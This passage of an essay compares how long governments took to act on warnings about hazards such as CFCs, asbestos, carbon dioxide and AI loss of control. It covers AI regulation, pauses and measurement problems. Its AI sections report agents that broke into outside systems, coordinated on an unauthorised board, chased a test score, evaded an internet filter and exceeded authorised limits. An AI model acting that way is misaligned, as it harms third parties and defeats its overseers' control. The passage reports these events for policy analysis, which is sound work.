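Wiener's fear that fast machines would act before people could intervene came true on a small scale in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Critch and Russell use it as an example of harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. People intervened and reversed the damage. The programs were not generally more capable than people, so the crash is at most evidence for the part of the warning about speed.

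The events of 2026 are closer to what Wiener and his successors had in mind. On 11–13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their ability to attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

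On 30 July Anthropic disclosed other breaches, in which three of its models broke into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest breach was in April.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the old warnings. The agents acted too fast for their owner, who learned what had happened only afterwards, and they crossed limits people had set for them. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. This closely resembles Wiener's complaint about purposes, since the agents apparently pursued the score, which was only an imitation of what OpenAI wanted. It also fits Eden's point about indifference, since the agents do not seem to have been hostile to Hugging Face.

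There are also good reasons to regard it as a different and lesser hazard. OpenAI had set the agents to work on hacking, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if their task had been booking flights. Anthropic's breaches happened partly because people made mistakes setting up the tests, a familiar kind of accident. People eventually contained the agents, and the damage was nothing like extinction. An agent pursuing a better score may not seek power over people. Against this, a more capable system with an equally narrow aim could do much more harm, but that is still a prediction.

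On the fairest reading, harm from a temporary loss of control over AI agents was first observed in 2026, and nobody has yet observed a permanent loss. The first clear evidence of the lesser harm thus came 67 years after Good's first hypothesis. Extinction can never have a date of observed harm, because nobody would be left to publish the evidence, so anyone who insists on observing it before acting is in effect choosing never to act. Wiener saw the same difficulty in training a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone by the time the machine had enough experience.

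### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

In *Warnings* (2017), former White House security adviser Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy looked for a general way to recognise good warnings. They call the people who give them Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. According to a 2017 review in Shelf Awareness, the book contains seven case studies of disasters that someone had accurately foreseen, then turns to current hazards, including powerful AI. The chapter on AI presents Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra.

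Clarke told the American website Big Think that their method for examining a warning covers the person who gives it, the decision maker who receives it, the issue itself, and the critics. According to another Big Think article, their Cassandras are always experts with strong data whom other experts dismiss. MIT News reports that Clarke told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a genuine Cassandra hands over the data and invites colleagues to prove it wrong, which they can't do. He also described a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people ignore a warning because nothing of the kind has ever happened. In *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, Garber (2017) writes that the experts in the book warn of what is likely to follow unless people take specific actions.

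| Warning | Relevant expertise | Evidence that others could test | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | No | None | Destroy all machines |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | None | Nothing |
| Good, 1959 | Yes | None | Give machines the aim of serving people |
| Wiener, 1960 | Yes | Draughts programs that beat their programmers | Understand machines as fast as they improve |
| Good, 1965 | Yes | None | Build the machine early |
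| Omohundro, 2008 | Yes | An argument, no data | Study the systems' motives before building them |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Partly (philosopher) | A longer argument, no data | Solve the problem of control first |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes, for many signatories | Abilities of GPT-4 and similar models | Stop training larger models for six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes, for many signatories | None in the text | Treat the risk as a global priority |

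First occurrence syndrome could explain why people ignored any of these warnings, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It would also apply to a warning about something that will never happen. The signatories of the two 2023 appeals hardly qualify as Cassandras, because that requires other experts to dismiss the warning, and so many eminent people signed. Yet most readers would think the signatures made the appeals more credible.

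Clarke's best test, the invitation to prove the data wrong, works badly for machines that don't exist yet. A hydrologist who predicts that a levee will fail can hand over measurements of the levee, but Samuel could not show that Wiener's dangerous machines would never be built, and nobody could refute Bostrom by experiment in 2014. If a philosopher's prediction goes unrefuted because nobody can check it, that is little evidence for it.

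A more basic problem is that Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria from warnings that had come true, so the criteria don't show how many false alarms had the same features. The European Environment Agency's collection has the same weakness. A blogger who reviewed Clarke and Eddy's book at bayesianinvestor.com (*Book review*, 2018) thought they were above average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it.

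Even so, the table helps somewhat with the three disputed dates. Good's 1965 paper does not count as a warning, because he was recommending the machine. Bostrom's argument in 2014 was better than that of the 2023 signatories, but they had better evidence. Wiener had some of both in 1960, and what he asked for would have been far less burdensome than a pause.

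## Artificial intelligence: which measures so far count as effective action

The people who warned about AI asked for measures ranging from modest research to a six-month halt in training. By December 2026, governments and companies had signed declarations, passed laws and briefly stopped some of their own work. These measures are easy to date, but it is hard to tell whether any of them reduced the risk of losing control of AI.

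### Promises without legal force

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI systems might do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate in studying the risks, but they set no limits on anyone. The declaration is therefore a sound date for a formal act but, like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, is of little use for dating effective action.

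AI companies have written their own safety policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to assessing risks and releasing models in stages. But a company can change its own policy at any time.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it.

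Officials and companies added dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. These deadlines could be used to date the accord's entry into force.

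The accord may also prove to be a step back. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that in June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The firm thinks he "went in the other direction" in September by endorsing what he called self-policing.

### Four laws and how authorities have used them

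| Law | What developers must do | When duties begin | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Have outsiders test the most capable models, monitor models after release, report serious incidents | August 2025 | Two rounds of questions to companies |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework every year, report serious incidents | January 2026 | State found the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold |
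| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus audits | Audits from 2028 | Audits not yet due |

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

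The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, asking how companies secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed these questions in Lisbon.

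Officials use legal power when they ask questions, but so far they have learned more about the hazard without requiring anyone to reduce it. The British asbestos inquiries of 1912 and 1917 were similar in that respect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act, with steps ranging from evaluations to removal from the market and fines.

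It is also unclear how far the Act covers this hazard. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape during company testing. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, complain that the Act requires a way to switch certain systems off but does not directly address human extinction. If the Act does not cover escapes during testing, August 2026 is the wrong action date for incidents like the one in July.

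Another part of the Act shows that whether a measure counts as effective action depends on which harm is named. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). As a share of turnover, that is more than twice the maximum for makers of general-purpose models. The ban is binding law on AI, but it does not address the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

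California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, SB 53 covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and puts additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The risks it calls catastrophic include death or serious injury to 50 or more people, damage of more than $1 billion, and systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own or escape their developers' control.

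The attack on Hugging Face looks like a small example of that. Yet California said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

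California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "entirely foreseeable" because the company had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The case rests on public nuisance and a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If the state wins, the first legal action to change how a company contains its models may come from rules that aren't specific to AI. Two days later, the state recommended new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

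New York and Illinois have followed California's model, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Congress did not enact the moratorium, and California's SB 53 could hardly have taken effect if it had.

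### Training pauses and a withdrawn promise

Druzin and colleagues remark that no pause followed the March 2023 letter calling for one. Companies paused several times in 2026, but they acted separately, and each pause was shorter or narrower than the one the signatories had wanted.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, Axios reported. This kind of training uses rewards to improve a model. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

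On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

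In February 2026, however, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later it paused some of its training anyway. A record of promises alone would therefore suggest that Anthropic became less cautious during 2026, and would omit this later precaution.

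Competition makes such a promise hard to keep. Abiri thinks companies and governments overrate speed, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, they aren't worth giving up safeguards for. But the same figures could make a company afraid to pause, since a delay of a few months might erase whatever lead it has.

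### Can a temporary step be an action date?

A measure can still count as effective action if it can be reversed, because almost any measure can be. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had legal force, but his successor revoked it less than 15 months later. An American court threw out most of the 1989 asbestos ban. Whether a pause counts depends on what has changed when it ends. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was meant to be temporary from the start, but it is still a reasonable action date because scientists replaced it with rules.

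A small calculation shows why. Suppose that training advanced models carries the same chance *h* of a disaster every month. Over *n* months of training, the total chance is

*1 − (1 − h)ⁿ*.

If the monthly risk *h* is 0.5%, a figure invented for illustration, five years of training carry a total risk of about 26.0%. A two-week pause lowers this to 25.8%, or leaves it at 26.0% if the company later makes up the lost time. But if engineers use the pause to install safeguards that halve the monthly risk, the five-year figure falls to about 14%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the safeguards, so the day they start working is a better action date than the day training stopped.

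By this test the August pause looks weak. One of OpenAI's agents evaded a control again only 23 days after the company restarted its largest run, so August cannot be the date when OpenAI solved the problem. This lapse was far less serious than the July attack, and the new safeguards may have prevented others. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model with a known fault away from the public, but it offers less protection against an escape inside the company, where the July attack began.

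All these steps are changes in conduct with clear dates. They should count provisionally, the way scientists treat a one-year fall in carbon dioxide emissions, until it is clear whether the companies' changes will last.

### Why nobody can count AI risk in tonnes

Researchers can follow the ozone hazard by measuring chlorine and bromine because they know roughly how much ozone each atom destroys. A tonne of CFC-12 does much the same damage whoever releases it. AI has no comparable unit of hazard, because two models of the same size can behave quite differently. The same model can also be harmless in a chat window but dangerous when it has internet access and runs as a thousand copies.

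The closest equivalent to tonnage is the amount of computation used in training, which is why SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but defend using it to decide which companies must register or file reports, since a mistake only causes unnecessary paperwork. It is much harder to justify as a measure of the hazard, because it would show no improvement when engineers made a large model safer, and a large improvement when they found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computation.

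The kind of harm also affects how easily we can tell whether a measure worked. Air pollution injures people every year, so doctors can look for a decline. A permanent loss of control over AI would happen at most once, and the years before it might look the same whether the risk was 1% or 30%.

### Four stand-ins for a measured reduction

The most obvious substitute is a count of incidents in which AI systems escape control. Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by mid-September 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face makes at least five. But that attack would count as about 700 incidents, rather than one, if each participating agent were counted separately. California found that the attack did not have to be reported under SB 53, whereas Virkkunen said that the companies had reported their incidents to the Commission. An official EU count could therefore include the attack while a California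 count omits it.

A count also reflects how hard people look:

*reported incidents = actual incidents × share that someone detects and reports*.

If actual incidents fall from 100 to 80 while the share reported rises from 5% to 25%, the number of reported incidents rises from 5 to 20. A good reporting law would produce this kind of misleading rise. The share reported may still be low. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Bonta's office said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

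Researchers get around this problem by testing models under controlled conditions and recording how often they misbehave. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported such a rate for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web. In a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

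The rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the rate of success, so Astra's could be almost five times Sol's even if Astra were no more inclined to attack. If both models tried in 30% of runs, for example, success rates of 21% for Sol and 97% for Astra would produce these figures, and the whole difference would be one of skill. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study that similarly found that many published tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. The distinction hardly matters to the people under attack, but it does matter to anyone testing whether safety training works. The figure also describes a version without safeguards that the public can't use. A low rate can mislead as well, because a model may recognise a test, or its developers may have trained it on similar ones.

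The share of advanced models that outsiders have audited would be easier to understand. Casper and colleagues found that, in February 2025, none of seven governments fully required independent risk assessments, and only China, the EU and South Korea partly required them. The current share is hard to calculate reliably because the Commission was still asking companies in August 2026 how they used outside testers. The share will probably rise sharply when the accord's signatories hire their auditors.

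That rise could happen without any model becoming safer. As National Law Review notes, the accord does not specify what the auditors must test or who they should be. A model might count as audited whether the audit took an afternoon or several months, and even if the auditor found it dangerous. The share also depends on which models are counted. If only those on sale are counted, a company could have every one of them audited and still have an unaudited model escape during training. Oversight can also fail in practice, as it did at Acre Mill, where inspectors were responsible for the site for decades but did not properly apply the British asbestos rules of 1931.

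Spending on safety research measures effort, and the research it funds can fail. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in being able to intervene when models misbehave, but the statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times gives no amount. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret. If a company's safety budget grows from $10 million to $15 million while its total budget grows from $100 million to $300 million, it spends more on safety, but safety's share of the budget falls from 10% to 5%. Accountants must also decide what counts as safety spending, since work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell.

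Of the four measures, the rate of misbehaviour in tests comes closest to measuring the hazard itself. To track it over time, outsiders would have to give every new model comparable tests that its developers had not seen, and report attempts and successes separately. If attempts kept falling while models became more capable, that would be decent evidence that risk had fallen. The two published rates for Astra and Sol show an increase instead.

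### The lead times for AI

| Event taken as the warning | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | EU AI Act adopted, 2024 | SB 53 signed, 2025 | EU enforcement powers, 2026 | Measured reduction in risk, not before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's first hypothesis, 1959 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | at least 67 |
| Wiener's article, 1960 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | at least 66 |
| Good's later paper, 1965 (precursor) | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | at least 61 |
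| Bostrom's book, 2014 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | at least 12 |
| The two appeals, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | at least 3 |

The lead time to the adoption of the EU AI Act is 59, 10 or 1 years, depending on which of the three usual starting dates is used. The lead time to the Act's enforcement powers is 61, 12 or 3 years. The choice among the dated measures changes each result by at most three years, while the choice of starting date, from 1965 to 2023, changes it by up to 58. People who disagree about whether the response to AI was slow are therefore mostly disagreeing about when the warning became credible.

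Measuring from the appeals of 2023 to the EU Act gives a lead time of one year, which makes legislators look quicker than they were. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the appeals can't have prompted it, though they may have affected the final text. SB 53 is a better example of a law that followed the public alarm, and its lead time from 2023 is two years.

The last two columns match only because both use 2026. The numbers in the last column will remain minimums until someone can demonstrate a lasting reduction.

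### Should governments act before they have proof?

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Newsom expressed a version of the worry about acting early when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk meaningfully without past data to check the estimates.

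Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to study than others, and a record without accidents can be falsely reassuring, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

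They also distrust some who ask for more evidence. A well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that it did not disclose. Tobacco and oil interests used similar language to delay regulation, as did Du Pont when it asked for "reputable evidence" about CFCs. This is a good reason to check who is asking, but someone with money at stake can still make a reasonable request for evidence.

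Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules require developers to keep records, assess risks or report accidents, as food companies must print nutritional information. Casper and colleagues concede that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025, nine of these were fully in place in the EU and one in the United States.

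Written records would also put pressure on companies. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers they discover, in case a court later sees the documents. If the law required the records, a company that ignored a danger it had documented would have a weak defense in a lawsuit.

Opponents can answer that early rules may target the wrong hazard. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, argue that science has to come before policy. They recall that in the early days of railways some people thought the speed of trains might disturb the minds of passengers and onlookers, and that there were proposals for six-foot walls along the tracks. The walls would have been expensive and useless. Britain's smoke rules after the London smog are a more serious example, since they relied on tall chimneys to disperse sulphur, which helped to spread acid rain.

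Casper and colleagues could accept the example of the railway walls, since the walls were a substantive measure. They might say that a cheap requirement to report disturbed passengers would soon have shown the fear to be groundless. But reports of mental illness alone would have given the government no information about boiler explosions. Process rules can also miss the hazard if whoever writes them decides in advance what is worth reporting.

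California's SB 53 is a process law. It correctly lists autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control among its catastrophic risks, but its reporting threshold is too high to catch an early and fairly harmless case. Opponents of early regulation can cite it as a rule that legislators wrote before they understood the problem. Yet the law was narrow partly because its critics had demanded more evidence. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the original bill, says Newsom should have signed the original. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed.

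The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise an article that requires strong evidence only for "highly committal policy", but their own position on substantive rules is nearly the same. They still disagree about whether audits, licences and pauses belong in that category. An audit may cost a large company little, while a long pause could make it lose its place in the market, so on Bradford Hill's view a pause needs stronger evidence. A duty to report every escape, however small, would cost little. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and it would be worth having even if the fear of extinction turns out to be mistaken.

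## What changes when every case is dated by the same rule

A fair comparison of lead times needs the same kind of start and end date for every hazard. People tend to choose a different kind of starting date for each one, so we can't tell from any of the lead times for AI whether governments were slower with AI than with asbestos or CFCs.

### Seven hazards under three rules

The table applies three rules to dates from the earlier histories. The binding measure is the earliest rule or condition with legal force adopted by any government, and it is dated by its adoption. Scientific consensus is dated by the first official assessment that accepted the hazard. A measured reduction counts only if it lasted, which excludes the temporary falls in CFC production and carbon dioxide emissions.

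| Hazard | First hypothesis to first binding measure | Scientific consensus to first binding measure | First hypothesis to measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 4 (1974–1978) | 2 (1976–1978) | 26 (1974–2000) |
| Asbestos (asbestosis) | 33 (1898–1931) | 1 (1930–1931) | 75 (1898–1973) |
| DES | 23 (1948–1971) | 0 (1971–1971) | about 43 (1948–1991) |
| Recombinant DNA | 3 (1973–1976) | No consensus on a hazard | No harm to reduce |
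| Acid rain | 18 (1967–1985) | 8 (1977–1985) | 13 (1967–1980) |
| Carbon dioxide | 32 (1965–1997) | 18 (1979–1997) | at least 61 (1965–2026) |
| AI (loss of control) | 65 (1959–2024) | −2 or lower (2026 or later–2024) | at least 67 (1959–2026) |

When lead time is measured from the first hypothesis to the first binding measure, the response to recombinant DNA was the quickest, followed by the responses to CFCs, acid rain, DES, carbon dioxide, asbestos and, far behind, AI. When it is measured from consensus, AI comes first, followed by DES, asbestos, CFCs, acid rain and carbon dioxide. AI moves from last to first and asbestos from second slowest to third quickest, even though the dates of the laws are the same in both rankings.

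AI ranks first because the EU adopted its Act before any official assessment had accepted the danger. This makes the figure negative, and it will fall further each year that the assessors stay divided. A law against an imaginary hazard would rank just as well, so AI's position is not evidence that regulators did well. Asbestos ranks well because the count starts with an official survey, which leaves out the 32 years between the inspectors' report of 1898 and that survey. Mesothelioma would need its own row. Most experts had accepted its link to asbestos by 1964, and Britain adopted its ban 34 years later, in 1998, so asbestos would be among both the quickest and the slowest cases.

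Dating warnings by scientific consensus is easy to do inconsistently. The usual consensus dates are 1976 for CFCs, when the US National Academy of Sciences accepted Molina and Rowland's mechanism, and 1990 for carbon dioxide, when the IPCC first reported. These dates give lead times of two and seven years, a difference of five. But if an academy report is enough for CFCs, the academy's 1979 report on carbon dioxide should also count, and the difference grows to 16 years. If consensus instead requires wide agreement among experts, the date for CFCs moves to about 1989, and the lead times become −11 and seven years, a difference of 18.

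The binding measures also differ in kind. The FDA told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women, and NIH's guidelines bound only the researchers it funded. The dates for acid rain and carbon dioxide come from treaties, so using an earlier national limit would shorten both lead times. Counting President Biden's 2023 executive order would shorten the lead time for AI by a year.

The reductions are the least comparable because they are measured by different quantities, which are ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic for CFCs, British imports for asbestos, cancers for DES, and emissions for acid rain and carbon dioxide. The DES date is inferred from the usual delay before diagnosis. Measuring asbestos by deaths would lengthen its count considerably. The European Environment Agency put British deaths from asbestos at about 3,000 a year in 2001, when imports had almost ended, and cited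 a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. The order may also change because the counts for carbon dioxide and AI are minimums. Carbon dioxide's count will exceed that of asbestos if emissions have not peaked by 2040, and AI's will if nobody has measured a lasting reduction in risk by 2034.

### How to make AI look quick or slow

Governments took 13 years to act on the ozone layer and one year to act on AI, if the ozone count runs from a paper by two chemists to a global treaty and the AI count runs from the danger becoming front-page news to a regional law. Both numbers are correct, but they can't be meaningfully compared because they start and end at different kinds of events. Other choices of dates could just as easily make governments look slower on AI than on ozone.

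| Comparison | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: first hypothesis for CFCs, public salience for AI | 13 (1974–1987) | 1 (2023–2024) |
| Mixed: observed harm for CFCs, Good's later paper for AI | 2 (1985–1987) | 59 (1965–2024) |
| Same: first hypothesis to first binding measure | 4 (1974–1978) | 65 (1959–2024) |
| Same: public salience to first binding measure | about 3 (1975–1978) | 1 (2023–2024) |

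The date of public salience for CFCs is approximate, but by June 1975 Du Pont thought the public worried enough to justify a full-page newspaper advertisement. The response to AI was about two years quicker when both are counted from public salience. That comparison overstates the speed of the AI response, because the Commission had proposed its Act in 2021, before the public alarm. The response to AI was 61 years slower when both are counted from the first hypothesis.

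Each hazard has up to 16 lead times, so two hazards can be paired in up to 16 × 16 = 256 ways, and at most 16 of these use the same rule for both. Most people who mix rules probably don't mean to mislead. They take the best-known date for each hazard, and that date marks different stages for different hazards.

### Why historians keep finding earlier warnings

Historians who know that a hazard was real can search old journals for anyone who mentioned it, and they will often find someone, whether or not people responded well at the time. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) observed that scientists have independently made similar discoveries in thousands of cases. Some made them almost simultaneously, and others repeated a discovery made years before by someone they didn't know of. If science normally works this way,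 we should expect to find old texts that resemble modern warnings, and finding one is weak evidence that anyone ignored it.

Merton called the determined search for such texts adumbrationism. He sorted earlier work into three groups: work that contains the later idea, work that overlaps with it but misses some of its implications, and work that only faintly foreshadows it. Weigert's 1907 experiments on chlorine and ozone belong in the third group. Arrhenius's 1896 paper overlaps with the modern warning about carbon dioxide but leaves out the harm. Good's four sentences of 1959 contain most of the modern argument about AI.

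A small calculation shows how easily chance can produce a precursor. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that somebody publishes a remark that later readers could take for a warning about a particular technology. The chance of finding at least one such remark in 50 years of journals is

*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%*.

The chance of finding an early warning is the same whether or not the technology is dangerous, but historians rarely search for warnings about harmless ones. More research can also make the earliest known date earlier but not later, unless historians decide that the earliest document was not a credible warning. Good's 1959 report, for example, adds six years to a lead time that used to start in 1965.

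To correct for this, historians could spend as long searching for old warnings about technologies that proved safe. If they found just as many, the age of the oldest text would not be evidence of neglect. An easier test is to ask whether a reader at the time could have distinguished this text from all the other worries in print, and what it would have given that reader reason to do.

### A longer count without slower action

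In cancer screening, where "lead time" means the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward, a similar problem is called lead-time bias. Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer when symptoms appear at 66 and dies of it at 70. His survival, measured from diagnosis, is four years. If a scan had found the tumour at 61 but treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but his measured survival would have been nine years. If every patient's disease followed this course, screening would raise the five-year survival rate from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life.

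The arithmetic is the same for hazards. Moving the warning date back by *s* years changes the lead time from *A − W* to

*A − (W − s) = (A − W) + s*,

even though nobody has acted any later. In medicine this bias makes doctors look better than they are, whereas in the study of hazards it makes governments look worse. It also penalises foresight. If Molina and Rowland had published in 1980, the lead time to the Montreal Protocol would have been seven years instead of 13, provided that governments had still signed in 1987. Yet the world would have been worse off, since the United States would hardly have banned CFC sprays in 1978.

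An earlier start date distorts the lead time only when nobody could reasonably have acted during the extra years. The 1953 trial that found no benefit from DES gave doctors a good reason to stop prescribing it, so the 18 years that followed were wasted.

Doctors avoid the bias by comparing death rates in groups that were or were not offered screening, with both groups followed from the same date. Researchers can do something similar for hazards by comparing the harm people suffer by a fixed year under different responses. The Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 asbestos victims by 2030 is one such comparison, and Willi and colleagues' model of an early end to CFCs is another. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what might have happened, but moving the warning date doesn't change the results.

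### Collections made up of disasters

The European Environment Agency's first volume contains only hazards that proved real, and this affects lead times as well as the choice of warnings. Governments that act quickly may prevent a disaster, and a disaster that never happens seldom gets a chapter. Suppose there are 100 real hazards, and that governments act on half of them after five years and on the other half after 30. The true average is 17.5 years. If disaster follows one in ten of the quick responses and eight in ten of the slow ones, a book of disasters will contain five quick cases and 40 slow ones, with an average of

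*(5 × 5 + 40 × 30) / 45 ≈ 27.2 years*.

Leaving out open-ended cases biases an average the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The second volume is somewhat more balanced. According to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*, five of the volume's stories show the benefits of a quick response.

The first volume's editors did look for false alarms. They asked industry representatives for examples, and some recommended an American book, *Facts versus Fears*, which described about 25. When the editors offered to use the strongest half-dozen, those who had recommended the book decided the cases were not robust enough. Others suggested the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. As with Asilomar, the quiet that followed Y2K could mean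 that programmers had fixed the problem or that there had never been much of one.

For the second volume Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, took up the question properly. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had published an earlier version of the analysis.) They then checked each case against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies. The list at the end of their chapter gives these totals:

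| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Ozone depletion and global warming are also among the 88, so writers in the 1990s had dismissed three of the seven hazards in the comparison above as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed all three as real. They also included the use of DES in beef, another real risk.

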